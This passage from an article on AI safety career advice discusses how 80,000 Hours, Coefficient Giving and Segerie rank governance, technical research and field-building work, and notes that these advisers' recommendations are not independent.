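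None of this contradicts Segerie's case for advocacy, because he mainly wants to reach the 100 to 1,000 people with the most influence over policy. Ministers and their advisers may respond to quite different arguments than the general public does.

### What advisers and funders recommend in 2026

80,000 Hours has changed its advice several times as the field has grown. In August 2024, it moved AI governance and policy above technical safety research at the top of its list of careers. It reasoned that governance was less developed than technical research, that governments were readier to act, and that even a technical breakthrough would need rules to make companies use it. It also cited a particularly large increase in jobs. More jobs make a field less neglected, but they can still be a good reason to join, because they let people do work that was impossible before.

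Another reason was that AI companies had begun to oppose regulation, so advocates might need more help. That is plausible, but strong opposition can also reduce how much an extra advocate achieves, as in the contest model.

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its emphasis from misaligned AI to a wider range of problems. It removed building effective altruism, improving institutional decision-making and global priorities research from its list of problems because it considers them ways of solving problems rather than problems themselves. It still recommends careers in them. In mid-2026, it listed power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration first among its core problems, and digital minds first among its "emerging priorities". Bias, privacy and copyright are in neither group.

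Coefficient Giving has been encouraging people to build up the field. Asya Bergal, who works there, argues that many people who would otherwise be the next hires at research organisations such as GovAI, RAND and METR would do more good by founding or joining groups that recruit and train others. Segerie agrees, and thinks advocacy also multiplies other people's efforts. He founded the training programme ML4Good, and says that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in the field, though some would surely have entered it anyway.

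These recommendations aren't independent. Coefficient was 80,000 Hours' largest funder in 2024, and both organisations give great weight to existential risk. The foundations behind Humanity AI are in effect recommending different jobs. When several advisers agree, an applicant should check whether they started from the same values and estimates.

The rankings also change faster than most people can retrain. A student who chose technical safety research in July 2024 because it topped the list would have seen it fall to second place within weeks. 80,000 Hours said at the time that technical research would still easily be the best option for many people who were a good fit for it.
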